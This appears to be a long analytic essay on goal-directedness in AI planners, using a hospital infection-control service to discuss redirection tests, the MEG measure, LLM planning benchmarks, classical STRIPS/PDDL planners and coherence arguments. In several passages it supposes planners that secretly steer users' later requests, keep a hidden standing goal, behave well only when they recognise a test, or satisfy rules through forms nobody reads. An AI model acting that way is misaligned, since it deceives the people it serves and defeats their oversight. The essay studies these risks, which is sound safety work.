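Christiano's question can be used to test a planning service. The tester keeps the situation the same, changes the goal in the request, and checks whether the new plans serve the new goal as well as the old plans served the old one. The head of infection control might ask for a plan to cut infections by a third and then, with the same ward records, for a plan to cut the cleaning bill by a third. If both plans are good, she has evidence that the planner works from task goals. If the plan for the cleaning bill repeatedly recommends hiring cleaners, something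 besides her request is shaping it.

The choice of the new goal matters, because switching from infections to cleaning costs would not expose a planner with a standing goal of being consulted more often. Such a planner could serve both requests well and recommend weekly consultations in each plan. In a harsher version of the test, the tester asks for a plan that works against the suspected goal, here one for running the wards with no AI system at all, and compares its quality with that of the other plans. The tester can also look for features that all the plans share and no request called for. Some of these will be innocent, since Armstrong's argument implies that "come back and ask again" is often good advice.

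A failed test can also have an innocent cause. The new goal may be harder than the old one. Developers also train language models to decline some requests, so a planner can fail the test by refusing to write a plan for harming patients, a refusal the hospital would approve of. An open refusal is much less worrying than a plan the system has secretly made worse.

Passing a test is weaker evidence if the system might recognise the test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a system with the wrong internal goals could still behave well whenever that is useful to it. The redirection test can therefore more easily show that a planner has a crude standing goal than that it has none.

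### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

The observer begins by picking out a decision, a variable that the decision might be aimed at, and a utility function over that variable. For every level of success a system could reach, the observer then works out the most random pattern of choices that would reach it. This yields a family of predictions running from pure chance to perfect optimisation, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. MEG is the score of whichever member of the family best predicts the actual choices, minus the score of a random guess. For a single decision with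 k options, it is

MEG = max over the family of the average of [log p(choice) − log(1/k)].

In their example, a mouse stands between two places where there might be cheese, smells which side it is on, and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese's side a probability of 0.8 and has an average log score of −0.50. A prediction of 50% for each side scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that walks at random has an MEG of zero.

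A planner's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which variable the observer picks. If the observer picks the text of the plan, the score is useless. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, because an observer can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly those outputs. A program that printed the same page in reply to every request would therefore score as high as the best planner.

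The variable could instead be what the ward managers later do, or the infection rate in month twelve. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect, so a planner whose reports nobody uses has no goal-directedness towards infections. If the managers follow its plans, the same planner running the same computation can score highly. MEG therefore depends on the setting as well as the system, which suits the explanatory sense but makes it a poor guide to what is inside the planner.

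MacDermott and colleagues add that an observer must include the instruction among the target variables to see the full goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions. This gives the redirection test a numerical form. Suppose that half of all requests ask for lower infections and half for lower costs, that the planner has one plan for each, and that someone always carries out the plan it returns. A planner that follows the request scores zero if the target is the infection rate alone, because its choices then look random, and 0.69 if the target also includes the request. A planner that always returns the infection plan scores 0.69 on the infection rate alone, as a system with a fixed goal would.

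Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. One objection is that goals of different granularity can produce the same behaviour. Someone who wants to win a tennis match and someone who wants to win it by a wide margin may play the same shots. A planner aimed at fewer infections and one aimed at fewer recorded infections will recommend the same disinfectant, and they differ only when a plan such as moving the frailest patients elsewhere becomes available. Another objection is that MEG treats the system as a lone agent in a world that doesn't react to it. With two mice, each guessing what the other will do, the calculation quickly becomes intractable. This objection is fairly strong for planners, because a hospital plan works through managers and suppliers who react to it and to one another.

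Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a small problem for the explanatory sense of goal-directedness, which was never meant to be independent of the observer, but a larger one for anyone hoping to infer a standing goal from the score. The obvious alternative is to look inside the system, which Xu and Rivera tried in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). They trained classifiers to distinguish the internal states of networks that had learned from sparse objectives from those of networks that had learned from dense ones. They assumed that sparse objectives produce goal-directed networks, so the classifiers can be no more reliable than that assumption.

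### Tests on language models

A low score on a task may mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal, or that it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has towards the goal it is given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result).

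Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and it could average 18 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure blocks. Its goal-directedness (GD) is two thirds, because it gains 2 cm of the possible 3 cm over random choice. A less capable model that makes full use of its ability has a GD of 1.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement carried random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, so a careful model would measure several times. To estimate how well each model would do on the whole task if it fully used its capabilities, they tested each skill separately, then simulated a model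 with those skills.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

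One task resembled the work of a planning service. The researchers gave the model the height of each block and asked it only to state how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Several models showed full goal-directedness on this task but fell short on others, most clearly when they had to gather information themselves. A planner that receives all its facts with the request may therefore look more goal-directed than the same model does when it has to find them.

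All of this concerns task goals. Everitt and colleagues say they measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, not towards any goal that training had left in the model. They suggest that training models to keep answers short or finish quickly may have discouraged them from measuring carefully.

The grid-world experiments by Arghal and colleagues come a little closer to detecting something that wasn't requested in the prompt. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, walk through small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. This could be a liking for keys, but it could just as easily be a habit picked up from the many texts and games in which keys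 matter. The behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the goal, and several of the model's planned moves. That is evidence of a world model and of planning, but it doesn't show that the model compared alternative routes, which the structural definition requires.

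### Five systems compared

The table applies the four senses to systems that people often cite on one side of the dispute or the other.

| System | Structural | Behavioural | Explanatory | Motivational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. It compares a reading with a setting and predicts nothing. | Slightly. It corrects for a draught, but has only one response. | Goal talk adds nothing to a one-line mechanical description. | Yes, in the thinnest form. It holds its setting and acts on it unasked, but does nothing to protect it. |
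| Route finder | Yes. It has a map, a destination and a search. | Only while it receives the car's position and can recalculate. | Goal talk predicts the route, but so does "it returns the fastest path". | No. A new destination replaces the old one. |
| Management consultant | Yes. She imagines outcomes and compares them. | Yes, at least until the contract ends. | Strongly. Her behaviour is hard to predict any other way. | Yes. She wants income, a reputation and further contracts. |
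| Language model asked for a plan | Uncertain. It may search, or imitate plans that people wrote. | Only through the user, who reports obstacles and asks again. | Goal talk predicts the plan well once the request is known. | Unknown from one plan. Redirection gives partial evidence. |
| Autonomous coding agent | Largely. It proposes changes, runs tests and keeps what passes, though the tests replace some of the prediction. | Strongly, within its task. | Strongly. "It is trying to pass the tests" predicts its shortcuts as well as its repairs. | Usually a task goal from its operator. Its training may have added others. |

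The thermostat has a standing goal of a sort but cannot plan for it, while the route finder plans well but has no standing goal. Neither is dangerous. The consultant has both a standing goal and the ability to plan for it. Her clients manage the risk with contracts and second opinions, and by remembering that she has interests of her own.

The last two rows can describe the same language model. The model becomes more goal-directed in the behavioural sense as soon as it is given a loop that runs its code and returns the results, but the loop needn't give it a standing goal. If the coding agent has one, the model may already have had it when it was only writing plans.

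## Classical planners: goal-directed search without dangerous agency

Classical planners are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a described situation to a described goal. They are clearly goal-directed in the structural sense, because anyone can find the predictive model, the goal test and the search in their source code. It is harder to tell whether a language model that wrote a plan searched for it. Researchers have run classical planners since about 1970, and the people who worry about AI agents don't worry about them, which suggests that ranking plans by their predicted outcomes is not enough to make a system dangerous.

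### States, actions and goals

The standard way of describing a planning problem to a computer comes from Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971), a paper about a program they wrote at the Stanford Research Institute for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. The program stored the world as a list of statements, such as "the robot is at a" and "box B is at b". It described each action by a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list to add. Pushing a box from m to n, for example, requires both the robot and the box to be at m. The action deletes those two statements and adds that both are at n.

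Anything that an action's description doesn't mention stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained in an earlier note, *STRIPS*, that they wanted this convention because a previous system needed a separate rule for everything an action left unchanged, such as a rule that the boxes don't move when the robot walks across the room. That system had to apply these rules after every step.

Planners today mostly use a simpler version, in which a state is the set of facts that are true at some moment. A planner may apply an action a in a state s only if s contains all of a's preconditions, pre(a). The next state is

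s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which means that the planner removes the deleted facts and puts in the added ones. The goal is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from the initial state, meets each action's preconditions in turn, and ends in a state that contains every goal fact. Facts that the goal doesn't mention may end up true or false.

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) defined the language for a planning competition. A domain definition lists the kinds of facts and actions, and a separate problem definition gives the initial state and the goal. Ghallab and colleagues wanted the language to express only the "physics" of a domain, with no advice about which actions suit which goals.

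### A delivery problem, step by step

Suppose a hospital needs a box of disinfectant from its warehouse. The hospital's van is at the warehouse, but it holds only one box and is carrying a box of blood for transfusions. The van can drive either way between the two places. At either place, it can load either box if the box is there and the van is empty, and it can unload whatever it is carrying. That makes two drives, four loadings and four unloadings, or ten actions.

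Loading the disinfectant at the warehouse has three preconditions: the van is at the warehouse, the disinfectant is at the warehouse, and the van is empty. The action deletes the last two facts and adds that the disinfectant is in the van. The goal is a single fact, that the disinfectant is at the hospital.

The number of possible action sequences grows very quickly with their length, so most planners use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how many steps remain, instead of trying every sequence. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, describe a well-known heuristic called FF, which solves an easier version of the problem where actions add facts but never delete them. In that version, a van that drives from the warehouse to the hospital is then in both places. Such estimates are crude but informative. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi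 (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that one such heuristic ranked problems by the length of their shortest plan with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across three domains, compared with 0.40 for a neural network they had built for the purpose.

A* is a search method that adds the estimate to the number of steps already taken and always continues from the state with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the plan A* returns is as short as possible. The table shows every state that A* generates for the delivery when the estimate is the length of the shortest no-deletion plan.

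| Actions so far | Van | Blood | Disinfectant | Steps + estimate | Search continues from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Warehouse | In van | Warehouse | 0 + 4 = 4 | First |
| Drive to hospital | Hospital | In van | Warehouse | 1 + 4 = 5 | Never |
| Unload blood | Warehouse | Warehouse | Warehouse | 1 + 3 = 4 | Second |
| Unload blood, drive to hospital | Hospital | Warehouse | Warehouse | 2 + 3 = 5 | Never |
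| Unload blood, load disinfectant | Warehouse | Warehouse | In van | 2 + 2 = 4 | Third |
| Unload blood, load disinfectant, drive to hospital | Hospital | Warehouse | In van | 3 + 1 = 4 | Fourth |
| Unload blood, load disinfectant, drive to hospital, unload disinfectant | Hospital | Warehouse | Hospital | 4 + 0 = 4 | Goal reached |

At the start, the van can either drive off with the blood or unload it. If it drives off, the estimate is four more steps: unloading the blood, driving back, loading the disinfectant and unloading it. The true number is five, but the easier version treats the van as never having left the hospital, so it doesn't count the last drive. If the van unloads the blood, the estimate is three, so the search continues from there and reaches the goal after continuing from four states. A search with no heuristic would work through all eight states within three steps of the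 start before trying a fourth step.

The original STRIPS program worked partly backwards. If a goal fact was missing, it looked for an action that would supply the fact, then treated that action's preconditions as new goals. In the delivery example, "the van is empty" becomes a goal because loading requires it. Classical planners have produced small instrumental subgoals like this from the beginning, but the subgoals can only be facts that somebody wrote into the domain.

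### Five features that might explain the safety

The delivery planner differs in at least five ways from the systems that worry people. Its list of actions is closed, its goal is an input, it has no model of itself or its reader, it stops when it is done, and it doesn't learn from results. A real example helps show which of these differences would remain in a more general planner. *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a task in ordinary language, drafts a general plan, then adapts it along two to four separate strategies. A language model scores each candidate plan from 0 to 100, and a separate system carries out the highest-scoring one.

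The delivery planner can't recommend bribing a warehouse clerk or closing the road to other traffic, because neither is among its ten actions. A faster computer would only find the same four steps sooner. GRASP has no such list, since a step can be anything a sentence can describe. Developers can bring back a list when the plan is executed, by giving the executing system only certain tools. However, this restricts the system little if one of those tools sends emails or runs code, since such a tool can do a very large number of things.

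The delivery planner's goal is one line in the problem definition. If the dispatcher changes it to "the blood is at the hospital", the same program plans for that instead, so it passes the redirection test trivially. A general planner also takes its goal from the request, but training may have given it other goals that nobody wrote down. Even if the request is its only source of goals, that rules out only a standing goal, and Wei Dai's plan for curing cancer by causing human extinction didn't need one.

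The problem has only sixteen states, one for each arrangement of the van and the boxes. The states don't include whether the planner is running or what the dispatcher believes, so no plan can score better by keeping the planner switched on or by misleading the dispatcher. Only the listed actions can change the state of a classical problem, so the model contains no one who could interfere. A general planner can hardly leave other people out of its model, since the success of the infection plan depends on what the ward managers do. A language model's training text also includes a great deal about AI systems and the people who switch them off.

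A* stops when it selects a goal state or when it has no states left to try, in which case no plan exists. A language model planning service would keep most of this behaviour, because it also returns its answer and ends, but its stopping rule would be vaguer. GRASP, for example, revises its general plan until another component judges that nothing important is still changing. Language models have also been poor at recognising that a task is impossible and stopping for that reason. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, on fifty tasks, ten of which had no solution. In 360 attempts at the impossible tasks, the models recognised the problem only 32 times. In any case, a stopping rule limits only the planner, not the plan it produces.

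If the dispatcher enters the same problem tomorrow, the planner will return the same plan, whether or not today's delivery went well. It can't learn which kinds of plans dispatchers approve more readily. In 1970, Nilsson and Fikes hoped to let STRIPS learn a little from earlier problems by saving each solution as a new action. A saved solution would only combine existing actions, so the program would become faster without gaining any new way to affect the world. A language model, by contrast, is trained before it receives its first request, and if that training rewarded results, freezing the model afterwards doesn't undo the training's effects.

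### Which features do the protective work

One way to find out is to remove the delivery planner's features one at a time. If it never stopped, and solved each new order as it arrived, it would be an ordinary dispatch system. If it had a permanent goal of keeping disinfectant at the hospital, it would send the van out whenever stocks ran low, perhaps at inconvenient times. It still couldn't resist being switched off, because none of its ten actions would let it. Researchers already let planners learn better heuristics from thousands of solved problems, which makes them faster. In all of these cases, the worst the program can do is put boxes in the wrong place.

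Suppose the planner still takes its goal from the request, stops when it has an answer and learns nothing afterwards, but its ten actions and sixteen states are replaced by everything a language model can describe. It could then return Dai's cancer plan. So most of the protection comes from the closed list of actions and the narrow model of the world. General planners lack both by design, since being general means being able to consider actions and facts that nobody listed in advance.

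The other three features matter more once the list of actions is open. A standing goal matters little in a planner that can only move boxes, but a great deal in one that can write anything to a hospital's managers. Even a short, closed list can be dangerous if it includes actions such as deleting files or releasing a chemical, so somebody still has to check what is on it.

### A harmful plan from a harmless planner

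The four-step plan delivers the disinfectant and leaves the blood on the warehouse floor. The search worked correctly, but the goal included only the disinfectant. The van had to be empty, and unloading the blood on the spot was the quickest way to empty it. Taking the blood to the hospital first was also in the table, with a total of five, but the search never returned to it.

If the dispatcher adds the fact "the blood is at the hospital" to the goal, the shortest plan has six steps. The van drives to the hospital, unloads the blood, drives back, loads the disinfectant, drives to the hospital again and unloads it. The dispatcher had left this fact out because they assumed the blood would arrive, and the planner has no objective that opposes delivering it. The infection plan that moves the frailest patients elsewhere results from the same kind of omission.

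Ghallab and colleagues' introductory example for PDDL has the same structure. Someone at home has a dictionary, and a briefcase with a paycheck in it. They want the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home, and moving the briefcase moves whatever is inside. With all three conditions in the goal, the plan has to include taking the paycheck out before moving the briefcase. Without the condition about the paycheck, the shortest plan is to put the dictionary in the briefcase and go, which takes the paycheck to the office.

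The description of the actions can also omit things. The delivery problem has no fact for temperature, and anything an action doesn't mention stays the same, so blood that has stood on a warehouse floor all afternoon still counts as good. A better search can't correct this. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) built a planner with computer-checked proofs that its plans are as short as possible. They point out that an inaccurate description can still yield plans that are unsafe in the real system. Given the dispatcher's original goal, such a planner would return the four-step plan with a proof that no shorter one exists.

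PDDL originally had a partial remedy. A domain could include safety constraints, which are background goals that every plan must respect. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a software robot that must not delete files that have no backup on tape. But the competition had not used these constraints, and the subset of the language for the 2000 competition left them out, according to *PDDL papers*, a list on the International Planning Competition's website. Such a constraint would protect the blood only if its author had thought of blood or of a broader category that includes it.

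### Planners connected to machines

Not all classical planners handed their plans to a person. Fikes and Nilsson used an early version of STRIPS in SRI's robot research, and they kept planning separate from acting. The search for a plan applied operators, which changed only the program's model of the room. Each operator had a matching routine that moved the robot, and the robot moved only when somebody ran these routines.

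In May 1999 NASA let an experimental program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe. Controllers on Earth supplied goals, a planner on board turned them into a schedule, and another program carried out the schedule and requested a new one after a simulated fault. At one point a timing error in the software kept it from switching off the engine, and engineers on Earth had to step in. No person approved each plan before it ran, which is roughly Dai's case of a plan maker connected to an executor. A failure could have damaged an expensive spacecraft, but Remote Agent could choose only among activities that engineers had described for that spacecraft, and none of those would have stopped the engineers from intervening.

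### Language models as planners

Until recently, language models were bad at the problems that classical planners solve. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp showed in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) that this had changed, and later extended the work to 2026 models. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, some with hundreds of objects, and checked every plan with a program that simulates it step by step. They also replaced the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner but removes the clues a language model gets from words like "truck" and "drive". The table gives the number of problems each system solved.

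| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 (language model) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (language model) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (language model) | 20 | 0 |

The best language model beat the best classical planner overall, but not in every domain. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31. It also needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core, often for only seconds. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that the model sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle, such as Sokoban, despite the random names. But in the four domains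 that it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names changed.

Weaker models depend much more on names. Debnath and colleagues renamed the facts in a block-stacking domain in stages, without altering the problems, and one model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. Models can also be worse at acting than at planning. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best score on solvable tasks was 77.5% for writing a complete plan in advance and 40% for choosing actions one at a time. When choosing one at a time, the models could check the current state before each action but rarely did, and one impossible action ended the attempt. These were not reasoning models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

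Pairing a language model with a classical search often works better than using either alone. In one arrangement, the model writes one heuristic for a domain, and an ordinary search uses it on every problem in that domain. On a public leaderboard of such heuristics, GPT-5's solved 450 of 720 problems, against 448 for Fast Downward Stone Soup, a strong combination of classical planners. Gestrin and Seipp had models evolve heuristics that work in any domain. Their best one solved more problems in unfamiliar domains than the strongest heuristic designed by people.

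LeanPlan applies the same idea to finding the shortest plan, which is harder than finding any plan. For each domain, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote a heuristic and a proof that it never overestimates the distance to the goal, which the proof checker Lean verified. With these heuristics, the planner solved 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the leading classical planner for this task. Each heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes to write and cost about $17. Jendrik Seipp, who worked on several of these projects, argued in a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a model as the planner is still rarely the best choice, and that having the model build parts of a planner is cheaper and faster.

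This arrangement also keeps the protection that comes from a fixed action list and a fixed goal. The heuristic affects only the order in which the search examines states. A bad heuristic can waste time or lead to a longer plan, but it can't add an action to the list or a fact to the goal.

That changes if the language model writes the problem description, translating an ordinary request into PDDL for a classical planner to solve. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this translation and uses a planner to check whether the descriptions work. A description can pass this check and still leave out the blood. The planner can't add actions during the search, but the language model chose which ones to list, and the dispatcher may never read that list.

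## Whether searching by outcome implies preferences over world states

The delivery planner sorts arrangements of a van and two boxes by how many steps lie between them and the dispatcher's goal, and hardly anyone would say that it wants the disinfectant to reach the hospital. Many people would say something of the kind about a language model that sorts plans for a whole hospital by their likely results. The reasoning behind this has two premises and a conclusion:

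1. A planner that searches by outcome ranks plans by the world states it expects them to bring about.
2. Anything that ranks world states has preferences over them.
3. So the planner has preferences over world states.

If searching by outcome implies preferences over world states, Bostrom's argument about instrumental subgoals applies to the planner itself as well as to whoever carries out its plans. A system that prefers some world states to others would gain by staying switched on and by influencing what people ask it next.

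### The thinking loop

Suppose someone has to cut a hole in a sheet of paper and climb through it. Unless she already knows the trick, she can't rely on habit. She imagines a way of cutting, pictures the result, sees that the hole is too small and tries another way. Some writers on AI call this kind of plan search a thinking loop. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, learns all three parts of the loop in training: an actor that proposes moves, a model that predicts their results and a critic that evaluates them.

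Some people argue that any AI able to solve hard, unfamiliar problems will contain something like the thinking loop, which proposes plans, predicts their results and judges them. They hold that the critic, the part that judges, amounts to a set of wants. Language models have no such critic, but their written reasoning often follows much the same steps. Some people add that the wants will grow in scope. A simple system may judge only how a user will react to an answer, but a more capable one predicts further consequences and has to settle conflicts among its judgements, so it comes to rank whole futures.

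The search loop needs a critic to judge results, but the critic can change from one search to the next. MuZero learns its critic in training and uses it in every later game, whereas a route finder's critic depends on the destination the driver enters. The woman with the scissors judges each cut by whether she could climb through, and doesn't need that standard afterwards. Predicting a result also doesn't determine how a critic ranks it. For example, someone who has never taken heroin may know that it causes intense pleasure and still not crave it.

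### Two ways of scoring an answer

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Given a request q and a description s of the situation, a per-request planner returns the plan p that maximises

E[ u_q(o) | s, p ],

where o is what happens if somebody carries out p, and u_q is the score that the request sets. E stands for the average over the outcomes the planner thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. The next request brings its own score, and this one lapses.

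A system with a standing goal has a single score, U, for everything that happens. It chooses a policy π, a rule for answering every request it will ever receive, so as to maximise

E[ U(o₁, o₂, o₃, …) | π ],

where o₁ follows from today's answer, o₂ from tomorrow's, and so on. Tomorrow's request depends partly on today's answer, so the system's own future inputs are among the things it can influence for the sake of U. The per-request formula contains no later requests.

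Suppose the head of infection control asks for a plan for the surgical ward. Plan X would prevent ten infections there. Plan Y would prevent eight, but it makes the ward collect data in a way that will lead her to ask tomorrow for a plan for the maternity ward, which would prevent five more. A planner that scores plans only by infections prevented in the surgical ward would choose X, while one with a standing goal of fewer infections anywhere in the hospital would choose Y.

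| Answer | Worth to today's request | Worth of the change in tomorrow's request | Per-request score | Standing-goal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The per-request planner returns X and the standing-goal system returns Y. The head of infection control might well choose thirteen prevented infections over ten if asked. But she asked about the surgical ward, and the standing-goal system gave her the worse plan for it and steered her next request without telling her. The totals would be the same if the five units measured the hospital's dependence on the service.

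A system could also fall between the two. Suppose it scores answers by u_q + λv, where v is a goal of its own and λ is that goal's weight. With λ = 0 it is the per-request planner, and with λ = 1 it is the standing-goal system in the table. It returns Y when 8 + 5λ > 10, which requires λ > 0.4. If Y scored 9.9 on the request instead of 8, any λ above 0.02 would be enough. A weak standing goal can therefore change the answer only when two answers are nearly tied for the user.

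A per-request planner can still plan for the long term, but it takes the long-term goal from the request. If she had asked for fewer infections across the hospital over five years, u_q itself would have included the maternity ward, and the planner would have returned Y. A request can concern outcomes as far in the future as its author likes, and a plan for a reckless request may be harmful whether the goal belongs to the planner or to the person asking.

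### Whose ranking it is

An examiner who marks essays against a mark scheme would rank them differently under another scheme, so her ranking shows very little about which essays she likes. The premise that anything that ranks world states has preferences over them leaves out rankings made by a supplied standard. A per-request planner's ranking likewise depends on the request, which is why Christiano's question about swapping the goal is a sensible test. The planner's own preferences might still affect its ranking where the request is vague, just as the examiner has to use her own taste where the scheme is vague.

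The ranking also depends on only part of each world state. A search scored on the recorded infection rate and the cost has no preference between two futures that match on both, even if the frailest patients have recovered in one and are dying in a neighbouring hospital in the other. This indifference is a risk, because the search will sacrifice whatever the score leaves out for a small improvement in the score.

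If the planner's score doesn't count whether the service keeps running, the search gives no credit for that in itself. As Armstrong pointed out, the search may still favour plans in which the service keeps advising people, because those plans work better. In a per-request planner, this affects which plans it returns but doesn't give it a reason to protect itself between requests, when it isn't scoring anything.

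### What coherence arguments add

Another argument for this conclusion appeals to coherence. Suppose a shopper will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a penny to swap a cherry for a banana, and a penny to swap an apple for a cherry. A trader can make all three swaps with her, leaving her with the fruit she began with and three pennies poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, including having no circular preferences, acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function. Some writers on AI risk concluded that very capable systems must end up pursuing outcomes, because such systems would not let others exploit them in this way.

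Drexler objects in section 6 of his report that the conditions are very easy to meet. A system meets them if it never does anything, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once, because a single choice can't conflict with another. He adds that a fixed function, such as a language translator, can't violate them, however much knowledge it uses.

Rohin Shah took the objection further. An observer can always write down a utility function that a system maximises perfectly by doing exactly what it does, whether the system is the program that prints the same page for every request or a robot that only twitches. An online reply to him, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, restates this as two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The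 writer accepts this as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

The connection may lie in what happens to incoherent systems over time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence pushes systems toward goal-directed behavior, even if it can't prove that they are already goal-directed. Yudkowsky similarly argues that although an observer can always invent a utility function that rewards going in circles, an AI scored on later results during training will lose points for doing so, and training will remove the habit. Shah agrees that developers may well build goal-directed systems, but he says the reason will be something about how people train them, and that the theorem can't supply it.

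This dispute is hard to apply to a planning service. Suppose three hospital departments ask the same service for help. One wants to swap supplier A for supplier B, another wants to swap B for C, and a third wants to swap C for A, and each swap costs £100 in paperwork. The service writes a good plan for each, and the hospital ends up with its original supplier, having lost £300. An observer who ignored the requests would say that the planner has circular preferences, but the planner has lost nothing. Any pressure to become coherent falls on the hospital. The planner would face that pressure only if developers graded its plans by the hospital's overall results during training.

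The theorem is also more informative about a planner than about a system observed only once. Shah grants that it has real content when observers know what a system would do in other circumstances, and the redirection test gives them that knowledge for a planner.

### Menus of options

A planner that offers people several options, as Drexler recommends, doesn't have to produce a complete ranking. In sections 25 and 27 he argues that people's preferences may not reduce to any known or consistent utility function. He proposes judging the options by Pareto criteria, which rule out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

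Suppose the planning service finds three plans. Plan A cuts infections by 33% for £400,000, plan B cuts them by 25% for £150,000, and plan C cuts them by 25% for £250,000. Plan B beats plan C because it does the same for less. Neither A nor B beats the other, so the service outputs both.

Offering both A and B is different from ranking them equally. If the service found a version of A that cost £390,000, it would prefer that version to A. If A and B were tied, it would also prefer the cheaper version to B, but it still offers both because B costs much less. No assignment of a single number to each plan can reproduce that pattern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A planner that offers menus does neither, so it has at most a partial preference ordering.

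A partial ordering can still go badly wrong. Suppose that moving the frailest patients elsewhere would cut the recorded rate by 40% for £20,000. If the rate and the cost are the only criteria, this plan beats the other three and is the only one left on the menu. Adding a criterion that counts harm to patients would return the others to the menu. Drexler says more generally that avoiding such options depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

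Menus also need shortening, because with many criteria hundreds of plans may survive the Pareto test, and the head of infection control will read perhaps five. Whatever rule picks the five is a ranking, and it could reintroduce a preference that the test kept out. The service could reduce this risk by choosing options that differ widely, or by letting her set the limits on cost and disruption.

### Plans with the right properties

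The premise that a planner ranks plans by outcomes can also fail, because the score may depend on the plan itself. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that developers might build systems whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties that aren't just about outcomes. Deference to the user is one such property. In the notation above, part of the score would be a function of p instead of o. The hospital's service might reject any plan that moves a patient without a doctor's agreement, however much the plan lowers infections. It could apply this rule without predicting that the move would turn out badly, whereas a search that scores only outcomes would need that prediction to lower the plan's score.

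Shah summarised Yudkowsky as saying that such systems are possible but difficult, because aims of this kind tend to weaken the reasoning from consequences that makes a planner useful. In this summary, the first very powerful systems probably won't have such aims. Yudkowsky corrected other parts of the summary but not this one. He also complained that optimists describe safe planners so abstractly that nobody can check whether one system could have all the properties they want. They imagine a system that designs molecular machinery when asked whether the planner is powerful, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked whether it is safe. He challenged them to name the task such a plan would accomplish.

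The infection plan shows why the challenge is fair. A service that scored only the properties of its plans could return a polite, lawful plan that prevents no infections. A useful service must also score outcomes, and a strong search for outcomes will exploit weaknesses in the rules about steps. For example, it may find a plan that gets each doctor's agreement through a form nobody reads. Shah thought measures like Ngo's don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes catastrophic. That seems a reasonable estimate for hospital plans, where people can read the steps and recognise a trick.

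### Whether language models have preferences of their own

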